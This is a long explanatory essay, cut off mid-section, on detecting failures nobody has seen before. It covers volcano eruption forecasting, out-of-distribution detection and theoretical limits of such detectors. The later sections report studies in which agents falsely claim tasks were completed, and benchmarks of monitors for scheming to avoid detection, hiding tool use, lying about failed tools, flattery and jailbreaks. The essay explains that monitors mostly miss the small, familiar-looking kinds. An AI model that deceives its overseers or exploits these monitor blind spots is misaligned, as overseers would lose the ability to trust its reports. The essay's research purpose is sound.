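Observatories anticipated 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and 43% at those with three or four and better measurements of ground movement and gas. They anticipated 29% at volcanoes with closed vents, where magma has to break its way out, and 15% at those with open vents. But more of the alerts at closed-vent volcanoes were for unrest that didn't lead to an eruption (42%, against 28% at open vents). Closed vents make rising magma easier to detect because they resist it, but that resistance may also stop the magma from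 erupting.

Officials also use judgement when they set alert levels, so a missed eruption may still have had precursors. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, they chose not to issue the highest alert while ash columns were rising 7 to 10 kilometres, because few people on the ground were at risk.

### Thirty years of forecasts in Alaska

In *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018) scored the observatory's warnings for 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes since 1989. They counted a forecast as successful if the observatory issued a formal warning before the eruption began and the unrest did not die down in between. Eruption size is measured on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, where each step up generally means about ten times as much erupted material.

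| Group of eruptions | Forecast | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No working local seismic network | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Working local seismic network | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| With network, index 2 or less | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| With network, index 3 or more | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| With network, under 15 years since last eruption | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| With network, over 15 years, magma erupted | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The groups overlap (all four eruptions in the last row were also large), so the table can't show whether size or a long rest matters more. Large eruptions can also come without warning. In 2008, Okmok had a seismic network and had rested for 11 years when it produced one of the three largest eruptions in the record. The observatory issued its first notice about three hours after the eruption started. More attentive staff would not have caught every such case, since in a separate check of 20 Alaskan eruptions,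 the earthquake rate rose abnormally before only 30% of them.

The nine successful forecasts came between half a day and 130 days before the eruption began, with a median of eight days. Eight days is long enough to move people or reroute aircraft, but the lead times varied so much that a warning gives little idea of when the eruption will start.

Cameron and colleagues also counted how often alerts were followed by eruptions. At volcanoes with seismic networks, the observatory raised the alert from green to yellow 31 times. An eruption followed six times and was already under way eight times. In the other 17 cases there was no eruption, or only an uncertain one. Excluding the eight late alerts, precision was about 26%. That is far higher than for foreshocks, although the comparison is loose because a yellow alert can stay in force for months. The observatory only once announced a likely large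 eruption that never came. This was at Spurr in the autumn of 1992, when it issued two red alerts a month apart after the volcano had erupted that summer.

### Pinatubo and Ontake

Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began in April 1991. Philippine and American scientists installed instruments, created a five-level alert system to explain the danger to officials, and raised the level as the unrest grew. Tens of thousands of people had left the surrounding area by 15 June, when the volcano produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. Pinatubo had the features associated with successful forecasts in Alaska: a long rest, a large volume of magma and working seismometers. The build-up was also long enough for scientists to add instruments after the first signs appeared.

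Ontake in Japan erupted around midday on Saturday 27 September 2014, during the hiking season, and killed about 60 people. Small earthquakes had become more frequent about two weeks earlier, but the instruments showed no clear swelling, and the alert stayed at its lowest level. Continuous shaking began only 11 minutes before the eruption. Researchers later combined the records of several GPS stations and found slight swelling that nobody had recognised at the time. This was a phreatic eruption, small by volcanic standards, and it was deadly because so many people were near the summit. Larger eruptions are easier to forecast, but the kind that forecasters predict worst can still be catastrophic if people are nearby.

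### The cost of an eruption that doesn't come

In 1976, officials on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated about 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière, while scientists argued in public about whether fresh magma was rising. The evacuation lasted more than three months. The volcano produced steam explosions, but not the large magmatic eruption that officials feared.

At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area beside Naples, the ground under the port of Pozzuoli rose by about 1.8 metres between 1982 and 1984. Officials moved about 40,000 people out, and the state built a new district to house many of them, but no eruption followed. The unrest was real, so better instruments would not necessarily have prevented the alarm. People lost homes, work and schooling, and the false alarm may also have affected how they respond to the next warning. A false alarm at a remote Alaskan volcano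 does far less harm, because the main danger there is ash in the path of aircraft.

In *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting*, Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026) compared the costs of false alarms and missed eruptions, using Ontake in 2014, Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 and hypothetical disasters. They calculated that imperfect automatic forecasts could cut avoidable losses by 30% to 90%, and that the best alarm thresholds kept misses low, even when that reduced accuracy. Both real cases ended in deadly eruptions, so they show the value of a warning more readily than the cost of years of needless warnings.

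### An automatic forecaster at Whakaari

Whakaari, an island volcano popular with day-trippers, erupted on 9 December 2019 with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died. Three weeks earlier, scientists had raised the alert to level 2, the highest for a volcano that isn't erupting. A week before the eruption, an expert panel estimated an 8% to 14% chance of one in the next four weeks.

*Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that could update its forecast every ten minutes using data from a single seismometer. The researchers divided nine years of seismic records into 48-hour windows and calculated hundreds of statistics for each, such as the signal's average, its trend and the strength of its repeating patterns. They kept the statistics that differed between ordinary windows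 and those followed by an eruption within 48 hours. They used these to train 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no rules. The monitor raised an alarm when at least 80 trees predicted an eruption.

The nine years contained seven eruptions in five separate periods. The researchers tested the monitor on each period after training it on the other four. It gave warning of five of the seven eruptions, 7 to 75 hours ahead, including about 17 hours ahead in December 2019. It raised 58 alarms, which covered 8.5% of the time, and an eruption occurred during five of them, a precision of 8.6%. Random alarms covering the same time would have coincided with about an eighth as many eruptions.

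Dempsey and colleagues also picked two statistics by hand and tuned an alarm to all nine years at once. This version raised only 12 alarms, with a precision of 50%, and caught six of the seven eruptions. They expect it to do very poorly on future eruptions, because they tested it on the same events they had fitted it to.

The researchers ran the original monitor live from February 2020 to August 2021. Whakaari didn't erupt in those 18 months, so the trial could measure false alarms but not hits. The monitor raised three false alarms, and distant earthquakes contributed to all of them. One followed a swarm about 85 kilometres away, and another followed a group of very large earthquakes, two of them about 900 kilometres away. A person looking at the records could tell that the shaking came from elsewhere, but the monitor lacked that context. Whakaari has roughly one eruptive period every two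 years, so a live trial would need decades to measure the hit rate well.

The researchers then filtered out earthquakes, rescaled the data and retrained the monitor after the first eruption of a sequence. In new held-out tests, the revised monitor raised alarms before five of the six eruptions that preceded the December 2019 eruption, with alarms covering 3.8% of the time, or about 14 days a year. It also raised an alarm about 16 hours before the December eruption, which the researchers had again kept out of the training data. The chance of an eruption within 48 hours was 8.1% during an alarm and 0.064% at other times. The revisions also removed the three false alarms from the live trial, but the researchers had designed the changes with those alarms in mind, so only a new live trial could confirm the improvement.

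Both versions missed the eruption of April 2016 at any practical threshold. Unlike the others, it seems to have been a pure steam explosion with little shaking beforehand. Dempsey and colleagues conclude that a monitor trained on past data can only detect an approaching eruption if its precursors resemble earlier ones. A sign may still have been present outside the 48-hour window. *Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption are transferable* describes a slower change, over about four weeks, in the balance between medium and high frequencies of shaking. This change preceded all five eruptive periods at Whakaari, including the one in 2016, and eruptions at two other New Zealand volcanoes.

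### Volcanoes with no eruptions to learn from

Most volcanoes have too few recorded eruptions to train a monitor on their data alone. Ardid and colleagues therefore pooled 73 years of seismic records from 24 volcanoes, covering 41 eruptions. For each volcano, they trained a monitor only on the others and then tested it on that volcano. They call the precursors "ergodic", meaning that watching many volcanoes for a short time can substitute for watching one for a very long time.

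Three volcanoes had enough eruptions for a comparison with a monitor trained on each volcano's own data. The last column shows the results of a simple rule that uses only the strength of the shaking.

| Volcano | AUROC, trained on itself | AUROC, trained on others | AUROC, shaking strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Bezymianny (Russia) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Copahue (Chile and Argentina) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

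The transferred monitor scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the local one at two volcanoes and 0.07 higher at Whakaari, where it also responded before the 2016 eruption that the local one had missed. Three volcanoes are too few to show that the loss from transfer is always small. The local monitors were trained on only a few eruptions, which makes them easier to match.

Across all 24 volcanoes, the monitor's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.58 for shaking strength alone. That is still far from a usable alarm, because only about 0.3% of the combined record falls within 48 hours before an eruption. With an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold might flag a third of that time and 5% of the rest, and about 2% of those flags would be correct. Ardid and colleagues say it would be premature to call the monitor good enough for operational use.

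Monitors trained on one or two volcanoes did little better than guessing on the others, and some did worse than guessing. Performance rose as more volcanoes were added to the training data, and levelled off at around 0.8 with roughly a dozen. More data of the same type would probably not help much beyond that.

The monitor didn't respond before the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle in Chile, although the record there began only 20 days earlier and the seismometer was 10 kilometres from the crater. At Ontake, its score rose before the 2014 eruption but was also high for long stretches when nothing happened. At Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland in 2010, the signal was ambiguous before lava first erupted from a fissure and became clearer before the explosive eruptions that followed. Ardid and colleagues had trained the monitor on explosive eruptions, so the fissure eruption was the closest case in their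 data to a kind of failure the monitor hadn't been trained on.

For AI agents, the equivalent would be a monitor trained on the failures of many agents and used on one that has never failed. The volcano results give some reason to think it could work, as long as the new agent fails in a way that some of the others did.

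## Does recognising unfamiliar inputs amount to recognising danger?

The volcano monitors had to learn from eruptions, even if at other volcanoes, but out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs no examples of failure. It means deciding whether an input, such as a photograph or a message, comes from a different source than the training data, and most detectors learn to do this from the training data alone. The idea is that a model works well on inputs like its training data and may fail on others. If so, an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would also cover failures that nobody has recorded. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists the European aviation safety agency among the authorities that stress the need for such monitoring.

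### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

Most detectors start from a classifier, a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. The simplest score is the network's confidence. The network computes a raw output z for each class and converts these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest of them is the maximum softmax probability:

score = max over classes c of e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k)

A monitor raises the alarm when the score is low. Suppose a classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks is given a picture of a dog. If its raw outputs for the three classes are 1, 4 and 0, the exponentials are 2.7, 54.6 and 1.0, so the score is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, for "cat". A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would not raise the alarm.

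A second family of detectors uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its raw outputs. Training images of one class form a cluster around an average μ_c. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features f to that cluster is

D² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest cluster. A deviation counts for more in a direction where training images hardly differ. If two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.04, a deviation of 1 in the first gives D² = 1, but the same deviation in the second gives D² = 25. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for language-model prompts computes this distance to a cluster of safe prompts and a cluster of unsafe ones, and raises an alarm if a prompt is far from both.

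Methods in the third family use a generative model to estimate how probable an input is, and raise an alarm when the probability is low. For text, the usual score is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the actual words.

### Unsure, unusual or new

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input is new. Low confidence means the model is unsure which known class to choose, and a large distance means the input's features are unusual, but a new input may produce neither low confidence nor a large distance.

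In one experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy on test images. The Mahalanobis distance then picked out images of dogs barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the details that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network hadn't learned them, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Confidence also failed to identify dogs in a small network trained on cars and trucks, which classified them as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

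A model can also have low confidence on familiar inputs. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for this research, has 1,000 classes, and some pictures show objects from several of them. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based scores separated only these pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

A better score might fix some of these errors, so the researchers estimated how many. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: objects outside the 1,000 classes (a set called ImageNet-OOD), close-ups of textures, and wildlife photographs. For each combination they trained a simple classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on images they had held back. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images, so the oracle shows roughly the best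 that any score based on those features could do. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, because the features lack the necessary information. (The oracle could only draw a flat boundary, so a more flexible one might recover a little more.)

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector has to use the relevant ones. The researchers reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, picking the number that worked best for each unfamiliar set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and wildlife, because distinguishing an unknown object from 1,000 known ones depends on different details than distinguishing a woven surface from an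 object. Choosing the right directions therefore requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, much as Lohmann argued that choosing a tipping-point signal requires a model of the collapse.

Generative models seem to avoid this problem because they describe the inputs themselves rather than the differences between classes, but an input that is improbable under such a model does not necessarily come from another source. Whether it does depends on how much more probable the input is under the other source than under the training data, and a model of the training data gives only the second probability.

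Li and colleagues show that improving a generative model can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their simplest example, the inputs are single numbers. Familiar numbers have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally probable, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far below zero fits the familiar numbers badly, but it rates larger numbers as less probable, and its AUROC is 0.92. They found the same effect with real image features. In another of their tests, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures as unfamiliar, and it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy copies even though it had never trained on them.

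*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also treats likelihood as unreliable. Its method instead checks where a generative model places an input in the space of random noise from which it normally generates images.

### Larger models and more examples

Researchers usually report the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, this is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar sets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images. The largest network, a version of Meta's DINOv2 pre-trained on internet-scale data, still missed between 45% and 56%. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle had an AUROC below 0.95 with this network's features, where 1 is perfect, and the best practical score did worse.

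Some apparent gains from larger training sets arise because the network has already trained on the kinds of images used in the test. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from a larger collection, and detection improved sharply in networks that had already trained on that collection.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a sample of unfamiliar images. The training improved detection of most new classes Li and colleagues tried, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the sample. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which a useful model should still recognise.

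Adding an "anything else" class has the same weakness. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and cups and skyscrapers served as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are more like porcupines.

Researchers have also trained several networks and used disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But this disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow. Networks trained on unlimited pictures of cats and trucks would stop disagreeing even about a picture of a dog, though it would still be a kind of input they weren't trained on.

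### Where detectors do well

Detectors work best when new inputs look very different from familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives results for a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0% |
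| ImageNet | Textures | 0.97 | 18% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Small photographs, 100 other classes | 0.92 | 37% |
| ImageNet | Similar photographs of other objects | 0.84 | 61% |

Broadly trained features also help. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 detected unfamiliar images well without any tuning, using only their distance to the nearest familiar images. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made it worse on three of four test sets. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation, since training a network to separate 1,000 classes may weaken features it needs only for other tasks.

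Detecting unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones is still largely unsolved. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images that had been mislabelled in ImageNet's test collection. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that had been labelled an electric ray. Two trained annotators examined every image separately, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The researchers tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, and the best pairing of the two missed 64.4% of the images at a 5% false-alarm rate. No combination in the study, including models that match images with text, missed fewer than 51%. The test is deliberately hard, because people had once mistaken these objects for the familiar classes.

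Some bad results come from flawed benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set contained a class the model had trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Li and colleagues found their problem on clean benchmarks, so this flaw doesn't explain it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* calls the two findings complementary and reports a similar gap between practical detectors and an oracle on different data.

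### Four combinations of novelty and danger

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of danger. The table shows what it would do in each case:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An agent makes a routine edit to a test file. No alarm, which is correct. | An agent uses a routine command to delete the wrong database. No alarm, so a miss. |
| **Unfamiliar** | A program that summarises news receives a recipe. A false alarm. | An agent searches unrelated files for a key and is about to use it. A correct alarm. |

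A novelty alarm would flag an unfamiliar but harmless recipe and miss a familiar but dangerous deletion. The recipe example comes from *AP-OOD* (2026), a study of out-of-distribution detection for text. Better novelty detection can't correct either mistake, because the detector has already classified both inputs correctly as familiar or unfamiliar.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms and missed dangers in image classifiers, counting a wrong classification as the danger. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images on 27 unfamiliar data sets, each with two networks. When the unfamiliar images belonged to entirely new classes, every alarm was justified, because the network had no correct answer to give. But in most of these experiments the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them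 on familiar images. The detector did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 80.4% after the researchers doubled the images' brightness. Given 1,000 images of each kind, a detector that perfectly recognised unfamiliar images would flag all the brightened ones, including 196 errors, and miss 63 errors among the ordinary ones. It would therefore catch 76% of the errors, but only 20% of the images it flagged would be errors. It is also unclear how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar, since accuracy falls gradually.

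Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate monitors on whether they catch the model's errors. That is easy with labelled photographs, but researchers can't measure how often a monitor detects a catastrophe that has never happened. A wrong label also doesn't necessarily cause harm, let alone irreversible harm.

A higher novelty score doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, either. *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (2024) tested whether anomaly scores rise with severity in six sets of images, including industrial parts and medical scans. Language models that can process images generally tracked severity better than conventional detectors, which the study attributes to their knowledge of the subject. A defect's severity depends on its consequences, which can't be learned from a collection of normal images.

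Language-model agents also produce harmful outputs that look familiar. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents reported completing tasks when the state of the software showed that they had not. These reports made up 3% of failures in one customer-service setting and almost half in others. Language models acting as judges often missed them, apparently because the judges relied on signs such as a confident closing message. A false report can use the same words as a true one, so an alarm for unfamiliar wording has little unusual to detect.

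### Tests on language models and agents

The most direct test of whether novelty alarms can catch unseen failures in language models is by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of failure. They then added two novelty scores, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

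| Kind of failure | Hits, guard model alone | Hits, with both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds in the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
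| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar kinds of failure in the first row. For the seven unseen kinds alone, the novelty scores raise the average from 31% to 39%. In one family of models, a small guard model with both scores added worked about as well as one 20 times larger.

But the gain is almost entirely in conversations that look unusual throughout. Flattery raises the average perplexity because it changes many of the words in an answer. A false statement that a tool has worked changes very few words, so its effect is lost when perplexity is averaged over the conversation. The three kinds that the monitors almost always missed are the ones closest to what software agents do. A novelty alarm can therefore also miss cases that are both unfamiliar and dangerous, if the unfamiliar part is small.

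The false-alarm rate of 1% also applied only to familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own but 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance's training data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average hit rate. Developers can therefore use a few examples to remove most false alarms of one kind once they have noticed them, but each new kind of harmless input can cause more.

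These were conversations, some of them with tool calls, and not long runs by agents. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, tested 25 anomaly detectors on teams of language-model agents that solved puzzles in a simulated escape room. About 20% of the 17,180 actions in the evaluation were errors. The detectors differed in how much they had learned about such errors beforehand:

| Training examples | Best AUROC |
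|---|---|
| None labelled | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| Some labelled errors | 0.80 |
| Fully labelled actions | 0.88 |

Only the first two rows are comparable to a warning of an unseen failure. Without labelled errors, detectors were often worse at spotting errors that ruined a puzzle than errors that did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the more serious errors can look plausible at the step where they occur. Choosing which puzzle to solve next requires planning ahead, and mistakes in that choice were close to undetectable, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across detectors. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate.

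Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, reports similar results for agents' plans. Standard detectors that had no labels reached an F1 score of at most 0.69. (F1 combines precision and hit rate, with a maximum of 1.) That is only slightly above the 0.67 a monitor would score by flagging every plan in a test set where half are faulty, which gives a precision of 0.5 and a hit rate of 1. A model trained specifically to recognise mismatched and malformed plans scored 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced sets.

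General language models miss many anomalies when asked to look for them. In *TrajAD* (2026), one small model caught 69% of anomalous agent runs, and about one in five of its alarms was false. Another caught only 28%. Both tended to classify the agent's actions as valid.

Unusualness can also appear too late to give a warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that follow a language model's answer word by word. Two scores based on the uncertainty or improbability of the model's words separated failed answers from successful ones with an AUROC of about 0.997. But at false-alarm rates of about 11%, most of their alarms came after the failure had begun. A simple length limit had an even higher AUROC, 0.999, and never gave an early warning.

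## What can be proved about monitors for failures never seen?

A mathematical proof can rule out a detector better than today's, which poor results for existing ones can't, because a proof can cover every possible detector, including those nobody has built. But a proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and what can be proved here depends almost entirely on the assumptions made about data the learner has never seen.

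### Safe examples don't show where safety ends

Suppose each situation is a point on a sheet of paper, and a straight line separates the safe points from the dangerous ones. A learner with examples from both sides can soon place the line accurately. But suppose it has only safe examples, all of them on a circle. For any other point on the circle, one straight line separates that point from every example, and another passes outside the circle, which makes the point safe. Both lines fit all the data, so the learner can't tell whether the point is dangerous. More safe examples show that the points they cover are safe, but the points between them on the circle remain uncertain.

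*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the cautious solution. The learner accepts a point only if it lies in every region that contains all the examples and could be the safe one. It never accepts a dangerous point, but it may reject far too many safe ones.

Whether more data solves this problem depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a collection of regions is. It is the largest number of points that the regions can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The areas on one side of a straight line have a VC dimension of 3, which is low enough to learn from safe and unsafe examples together. Learning from safe examples alone also requires the overlaps of these areas to have a finite VC dimension. This is impossible because the overlaps include polygons with any number of sides, which can divide any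 number of points on a circle in every way. If the learner knows that the safe region is a box, such as a range of temperatures combined with a range of pressures, the overlaps are also boxes and their VC dimension is finite. The learner can then accept the smallest box around the safe examples, which becomes accurate as the data grow.

### The impossibility theorems

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a single learning method can work for a whole range of familiar and unfamiliar sources. The method sees n examples from the familiar source and picks a detector h from a collection H. At test time, an unknown share α of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar source. If R_in is the detector's error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones, its overall error is

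R(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

OOD detection is learnable if the expected gap between this error and that of the best detector in H shrinks to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of sources under consideration.

Without restrictions on the sources, no method achieves this, except in the trivial case where H offers only one way to divide the inputs. One reason is that the sources may overlap. Suppose familiar numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. A detector should accept the numbers between 0.5 and 1 if most inputs are familiar and reject them if most are unfamiliar, but the training data contain no information about how common each kind is.

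Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even if the sources never overlap. Their result covers collections of classifiers that have a finite VC dimension and can reject any given input and accept unlimited numbers of others. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a method can learn from labelled examples, but that isn't enough here. They also prove similar results for AUROC, so a better threshold alone wouldn't fix the problem.

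Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the second result to detectors of any kind and to methods that can collect any number of familiar examples. They show that no method can guarantee an error below α(1 − α) for all pairs of non-overlapping sources, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 1.96%. Accepting every input gives an error of 2%, so in the worst case training a detector gains almost nothing.

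*Learning to Test* (2026) considers two systems that behave identically under all the conditions in the baseline data, although only one of them meets the required standard in deployment. The available data are the same for both, so any test raises the alarm equally often for both. Its hit rate on the bad system therefore can't exceed its false-alarm rate on the good one, so the test does no better than raising alarms at random.

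Updating the detector after deployment doesn't avoid the problem unless someone labels the new data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a worst-case upper limit on the share of its hit rate that a detector updated without labels can keep at a fixed false-alarm rate. The limit is about 34% when the false-alarm rate is 5% and one in ten incoming inputs is unfamiliar. Monitors that reduce each input to a single score have a further limitation. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that whenever different inputs can share a score, some different source produces exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, if familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the score is the distance from zero, a source that produces only the positive numbers has the same score distribution.

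### Assumptions that make learning possible

Fang and colleagues show that when the sources don't overlap and detectors are built from sufficiently large neural networks, OOD detection is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. In a finite set, every familiar input that matters turns up eventually. This is little help in practice, because even the set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images has more than 10^7,000 members.

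When the familiar source is one of a finite number of candidates, learning is possible if and only if another condition holds, which Fang and colleagues call compatibility. For each candidate, a single detector in H must be close to the best both on familiar inputs and against every unfamiliar source that might accompany that candidate.

A gap between the sources also helps. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, and the learner knows τ, it can accept everything within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as the examples fill the space. Garov and Chaudhuri compare this with other assumptions, and distinguish between learning eventually and knowing in advance how many examples will be enough:

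| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable eventually? | Enough examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
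| The same, and familiar inputs don't concentrate on its edge | Yes | No |

The circle explains the last two rows. If nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, a polygon with examples as its corners still leaves out nearly all of those inputs, however many examples it uses.

Even if there is a gap, the method may need an enormous number of examples. If the gap is a tenth of the region's width, covering a two-dimensional region takes on the order of 100 examples, and covering a ten-dimensional one takes on the order of ten billion. Familiar data also can't confirm that there is a gap, because that depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are.

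These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular task. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have helpful properties. This is consistent with the image tests, where detectors did best when new inputs looked very different from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues leave open the theory of near misses, such as one species of fish mistaken for another, though the smooth-density row gives a partial answer.

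### How small risks add up

All of these theorems are about unfamiliarity, not danger. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study danger directly. In each round, an agent faces a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the chance that round t passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

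μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T

The formula doesn't require the risks to be independent, because each payoff already takes the earlier rounds into account. If every payoff is 0.999, each round carries a one-in-a-thousand risk, and the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. This is close to 1/e because the risks add up to one expected catastrophe.

| Risk per round | Survive 100 rounds | Survive 1,000 rounds | Survive 10,000 rounds |
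|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Theories of learning usually aim for an average loss per round that falls to zero, which is too weak a goal here. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in each of T rounds is 1/√T. This risk falls towards zero as T grows, but with 10,000 rounds it is still 1% per round, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving them all. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to go to zero, where regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's.

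The agent never observes the payoffs. After a round, anyone can see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn about danger only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some reason to apply an answer from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

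|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.002.

### An agent that asks too rarely

The agent should also become self-sufficient, which means that the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. Without further assumptions, it can't do this safely. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor was certain to avoid.

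The proof represents situations as random numbers between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. An answer about which action is safe in one section gives no information about any other section.

Take a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1. The wrong action then carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and guesses wrongly there about half the time. That makes some 450,000 wrong actions, with 11 expected catastrophes among them, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000. (The number of sections matters. With as many sections as rounds, each wrong action would be so nearly safe that even an agent that was always wrong would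 survive at least 60% of the time.)

### When asking for help is enough

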